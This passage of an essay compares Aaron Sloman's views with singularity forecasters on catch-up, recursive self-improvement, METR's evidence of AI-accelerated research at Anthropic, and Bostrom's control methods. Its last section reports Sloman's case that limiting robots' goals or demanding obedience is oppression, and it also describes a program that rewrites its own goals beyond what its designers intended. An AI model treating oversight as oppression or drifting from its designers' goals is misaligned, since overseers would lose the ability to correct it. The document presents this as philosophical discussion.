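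*Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort et al., 2025), a more recent paper, disputes the starting point. It tracked patenting by US firms over 46 years and found that the number of patents per researcher had risen, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. The decline was in growth unrelated to patents. Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms can spread one invention over several patents. Still, rising output per researcher is hard to reconcile with a research workforce close to running out of productive years. Together, the studies support a gradual rise in the effort needed to reach the frontier, but give no reason to expect a halt within a century.

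### The classification of finite simple groups

One mathematical theorem comes close to reproducing the problem. A group is, roughly, the set of symmetries of an object, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 authors published the proof in several hundred journal articles, mostly between 1955 and 2004, according to Wikipedia's *Classification of finite simple groups*. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*, from 1985, put the proof's length at 15,000 pages. Reading it at five pages every working day would take about 12 years.

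The mathematicians coped by dividing up the work. Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon then set out to write a shorter proof of perhaps 5,000 pages. In the model, cutting K to a third would delay the singularity by about 110 years and reduce the reading time to 4 years. But the rewriting has taken decades, and Gorenstein died in 1992, long before it was complete.

Another option is to translate the proof into a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. In a Lean community (2024) discussion, one participant thought it would be hopeless to ask people to do this because the proof is so long, and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI.

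A computer-checked proof eases catch-up for mathematicians who only want to use a theorem, because they can learn what it states and trust the computer for the rest. This saves less work than it may seem to, since mathematicians often use theorems with long proofs, such as the classification, without having read the whole proof. The computer check mainly gives them a better reason to trust the result.

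AI agents benefited from a similar division between statements and proofs when Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents in early attempts lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of the theorem statements and their dependencies. Agents used the map to choose what to prove next, and many could work in parallel. The proof took 11 days and contains 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform. A person reading a thousand lines per working day would need 52 years to finish it.

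Someone who wants to extend the theory of groups gains less from a checked proof, because knowing that every step is valid does not explain why the argument works or which of its methods might work elsewhere. A formal proof can help a little by recording exactly which results depend on which, so a reader can find the part that matters and skip the rest. An AI tutor might then explain that part, but that is a separate task from checking the proof.

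Translating a proof that people have written adds little to what people don't understand, since its authors worked out the ideas themselves. The risk is greater when a machine finds a result first. If the proof is short and has a clear idea, it may be easy to learn and may even shorten the route to the frontier. But a proof of millions of lines, with no human author who knows why it works, adds to K without increasing the number of people who can teach it. If machines produced many such proofs, knowledge could keep growing after people had stopped catching up, and the brake in the model would no longer slow it.

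## Where Sloman and the forecasters disagree

Sloman does not name Vinge, Kurzweil or Bostrom in his note on "Singularity" or in the commentary, where he answers Schmidhuber, so his disagreements with them are inferred from what each of them wrote. The disagreements concern whether anyone must understand intelligence before building or forecasting it, whether machines would also struggle to catch up with existing knowledge, whether progress in AI speeds up further progress, and where the danger lies. Sloman wrote very little about self-reinforcing progress. The philosopher Thorstad makes the skeptical case in far more detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

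### Building without understanding

Sloman's premise is that forecasters must know what natural intelligence includes. This is easily confused with the claim that engineers must understand intelligence to build it, which some of the forecasters once leaned toward. I. J. Good expected that designers would need to understand the brain or thought better, and much of Kurzweil's 2005 case relied on reverse-engineering the brain.

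Later AI research has counted against the engineering claim. Intelligence had already evolved without anyone understanding it, and large language models are a second case. Their developers write the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what a model does. Models have kept improving even though nobody can fully explain how the trained models work.

People can also forecast without understanding, up to a point. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles in their records, with no theory of gravity, and Kurzweil's extrapolations work in a similar way. But this method needs a quantity that keeps its meaning as it grows, such as calculations per second. Sloman's complaint is stronger when the forecast is about intelligence, which may not be such a quantity. Thorstad points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in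 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent.

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who defend the intelligence explosion in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), accept that no precise, objective measure of general intelligence extends far beyond the human range, but they think their argument does not need one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the narrower abilities that matter for AI research are "getting harder to measure". Surveys of experts do not solve the problem either, because Sloman's complaint is that most AI researchers have not noticed what is missing. In one survey that Thorstad cites, the median AI researcher gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050.

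Sloman can answer that engineers have not built what he meant by intelligence. The strength of this answer depends on which abilities a forecast requires. Bostrom's superintelligence must outdo people in virtually all domains, so a machine that proved theorems but could not work out how to build the toy crane might not qualify. Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 requires only success in conversation, and an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is good at AI research. Sloman's answer is therefore reasonable against claims that machines will soon do everything people and animals do, but weak against claims that they will soon speed up their own development.

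### Copies and catch-up

The Singularity of Cognitive Catch-up arises because every child starts with almost no knowledge, whereas anyone who copies a trained model copies its knowledge too. If a field takes 20 years to learn, a thousand people need 20,000 years of study between them, and the next thousand need the same again. Developers can train a model once and run a thousand copies without repeating the training.

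Machines might also learn faster. Kuipers, in *What about the Singularity?*, imagines that his laboratory builds a human-level AI around noon one Friday and leaves it running over the weekend. He estimates that electronics are six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain. At the low end of that range, a million times human speed, the AI would live through about 8,200 years by noon on Monday and could complete a 20-year education in less than 11 minutes. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* discusses whether AIs would be smarter than people or just faster. The difference matters for Vinge's claim about prediction, but speed alone would be enough to overcome a shortage of learning time. However, the calculation assumes that only thinking takes time. Learning something that requires a five-year experiment would still take five years.

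A copy still lacks whatever people or other copies have discovered since its training ended. If a thousand copies spend a month on different problems, each must then learn what the others found or rely on a shared record. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem needed their shared map for a similar reason. Machines would have to coordinate, as human specialists do, but would not have to educate each new generation from the beginning.

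Foresight Institute's *Learning and AGI* compares an individual with the scientific community. A person learns a limited amount and then dies, while the community could in theory go on learning forever, and it can recruit more members as knowledge grows. But the human community lasts only because new members keep catching up, whereas a community of programs could keep and copy its most experienced members.

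Thorstad accepts that artificial agents excel at maintaining large stocks of knowledge. He doubts that this would keep research from slowing down, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first, whoever is looking for them. He compares research to fishing a pond without putting the fish back, which leaves only the shrewder fish in deeper water. If he is right, good ideas could become scarcer even for machines that had escaped the burden of knowledge entirely.

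Vinge and Kurzweil describe ways to ease the problem for people. Vinge's amplified humans would have less to learn because they could draw on knowledge held in computers or by other members of a team. Kurzweil's merged humans would do much of their thinking outside the skull, in software that might be as easy to copy as any other. But Sloman's work on children suggests an objection. A brain link could deliver the fact that one-to-one correspondence is transitive, but children come to see why it must be. Engineers might not be able to transfer that insight without the understanding of natural intelligence that Sloman says they lack. Kurzweil does not expect the merger until the 2030s, so it has not yet been tested.

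### Whether improvement feeds on itself

Good, Vinge and Bostrom all describe a loop in which better machines speed up the creation of still better ones. Sloman doesn't discuss this loop in his note or his commentary. His argument suggests only that it may not start soon, if AI research depends on abilities that machines lack. Loosemore and Goertzel also set a demanding condition, which is that an AI must be able to understand its own design. They say an intelligence explosion begins when such an AI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system with roughly as broad a range of abilities as a person.

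Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that a long period of accelerating growth will then leave them orders of magnitude ahead. Even steady exponential growth may be too slow for an explosion, since at 2% a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. In one of Bostrom's models, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad warns that fast growth often levels off. A 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026.

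He thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

- Ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but less than one in the 2000s.
- A single slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole runs only ten times faster.
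- Hardware runs into physical limits, including heat and the size of atoms, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- Performance may grow much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains.

The philosopher David Chalmers defends the loop by arguing that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He points to Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person helped produce the computer. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, is weak evidence about later returns. Whether gains hold steady or shrink makes a large difference over many rounds. A system that starts at 100 points and gains 10 in every round reaches 200 after ten rounds and keeps growing. If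 each gain is only four-fifths of the one before, the system never gets past 150.

Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance, which means that each further gain would require little effort. Bostrom suggests, for example, that engineers could quickly simplify the first emulation of a human brain, or give an AI far more text to learn from. Thorstad finds such improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough.

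METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides direct evidence about the loop in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

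As a rough calculation, if the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the added 1, or 40% of the new total. Bostrom's crossover comes when that share passes 50%. The calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing before the acceleration and that its help simply adds to people's work, when in practice it may make their work more productive. The new pace is also uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. At 1.4, with the same 80%, AI's share of the total falls to 23%.

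Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling suggests that AI is helping to improve AI, but a loop also requires the improved models to keep raising the pace.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. METR's finding partly answers Thorstad, who expected such obstacles but allows that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. His view is therefore compatible with another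 year of acceleration, but not with continued acceleration over many generations of models.

Much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so, as Lorica notes, it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. AI could double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the important ideas. The supply of ideas would then limit the whole process. Models have settled long-open problems in mathematics, so it would be too strong to conclude that they cannot invent. But a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, whereas researchers have to run expensive experiments to see whether a new way of training AI works.

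Forecasts have predicted AI progress both too early and too late. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. In November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that the doubled pace put progress several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might speed up its own development.

Progress faster than *AI 2027* predicted counts against the assumption that enthusiasm always leads forecasters to exaggerate. It does not refute Sloman, who objects to predictions that machines will match natural intelligence, not to claims about how fast one company improves its models on well-defined tasks. Good's mistake gives little support to Sloman's expectation that machines will need more than a few decades from now to match natural intelligence.

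### Robots as threats and as victims

Bostrom fears that a superior agent might harm people, whereas Sloman, in the 1978 Epilogue, worried mainly that people would mistreat intelligent machines. He expected machines to think and feel one day, but doubted that anyone should build such machines, because he thought people were, on the whole, unfit to look after "a new form of life".

Sloman thought a really helpful robot would need desires, attitudes and emotions, including a sense of urgency when things go wrong. To cope with changing circumstances, some robots would also have to develop their motives through experience, so they might come to want things their designers had not foreseen. Sloman asked whether people would take account of those desires, and whether they would let young robots "thirsty for knowledge" into schools or let robots vote. He thought they probably wouldn't. Judging by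 history, he thought people would exploit and enslave robots, or at least discriminate against them.

People might suppress the robots by force, but Sloman thought it might be even worse to protect human interests by designing robots with limits on what they could want or understand. He compared this to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the state deliberately produces people of limited ability for menial work. He observed that many readers find that abhorrent but would not mind similar treatment for robots, and he asked whether it was too extreme to call this attitude racialism.

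In 2002 Sloman added a link to an essay titled *Why Asimov's laws of robotics are unethical*. In Isaac Asimov's fiction, a robot must not injure a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and may protect itself only when neither rule forbids it. A robot would therefore have to destroy itself if someone ordered it to and no human would be harmed. The Epilogue suggests that Sloman would object because the laws put people's interests first, however intelligent the robot is and whatever it wants.

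Sloman's moral disagreement with Bostrom is sharpest over how to control a superintelligence. One method Bostrom considers is "stunting", which means limiting its intellectual abilities or its access to information. Sloman would consider it a form of oppression to do this to a robot with desires of its own. But Bostrom also considers the welfare of machines. In *Superintelligence* he warns of "mind crime", in which a computer harms conscious minds that it is simulating.

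They also make different assumptions about motives. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to keep its final goal, because changing that goal would make the superintelligence less likely to achieve it. Sloman, elsewhere in his book, describes a program that revises its goals, its ways of choosing between goals and even its ways of changing, until its designers would no longer recognize it. He regards this as a kind of freedom. Such a program might abandon a foolish goal like making paperclips, but it might equally abandon a good one, so it is not obviously safer for people than Bostrom's superintelligence.

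Sloman did not assume that people would remain in charge. His "only hope" was that they would have the luck to produce machines wise enough to teach them to overcome their prejudices. Failing that, he joked, generous robots might keep people in reserves where they could harm only one another. In 2015 he linked to a comic strip that he thought expressed a similar idea. In it, a human assumes that a robot is about to kill everyone, and the suggestion baffles the robot.

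Researchers have begun to monitor parts of the danger that concerns Bostrom. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sloman's concern has no comparable measure, because there is no accepted test of whether a machine has desires that people could frustrate. If Sloman is right that machines are still far from having minds like those of animals, the mistreatment of robots may be a distant problem. Bostrom's danger could arrive much sooner, since a machine can pursue a harmful goal very capably without feeling anything.
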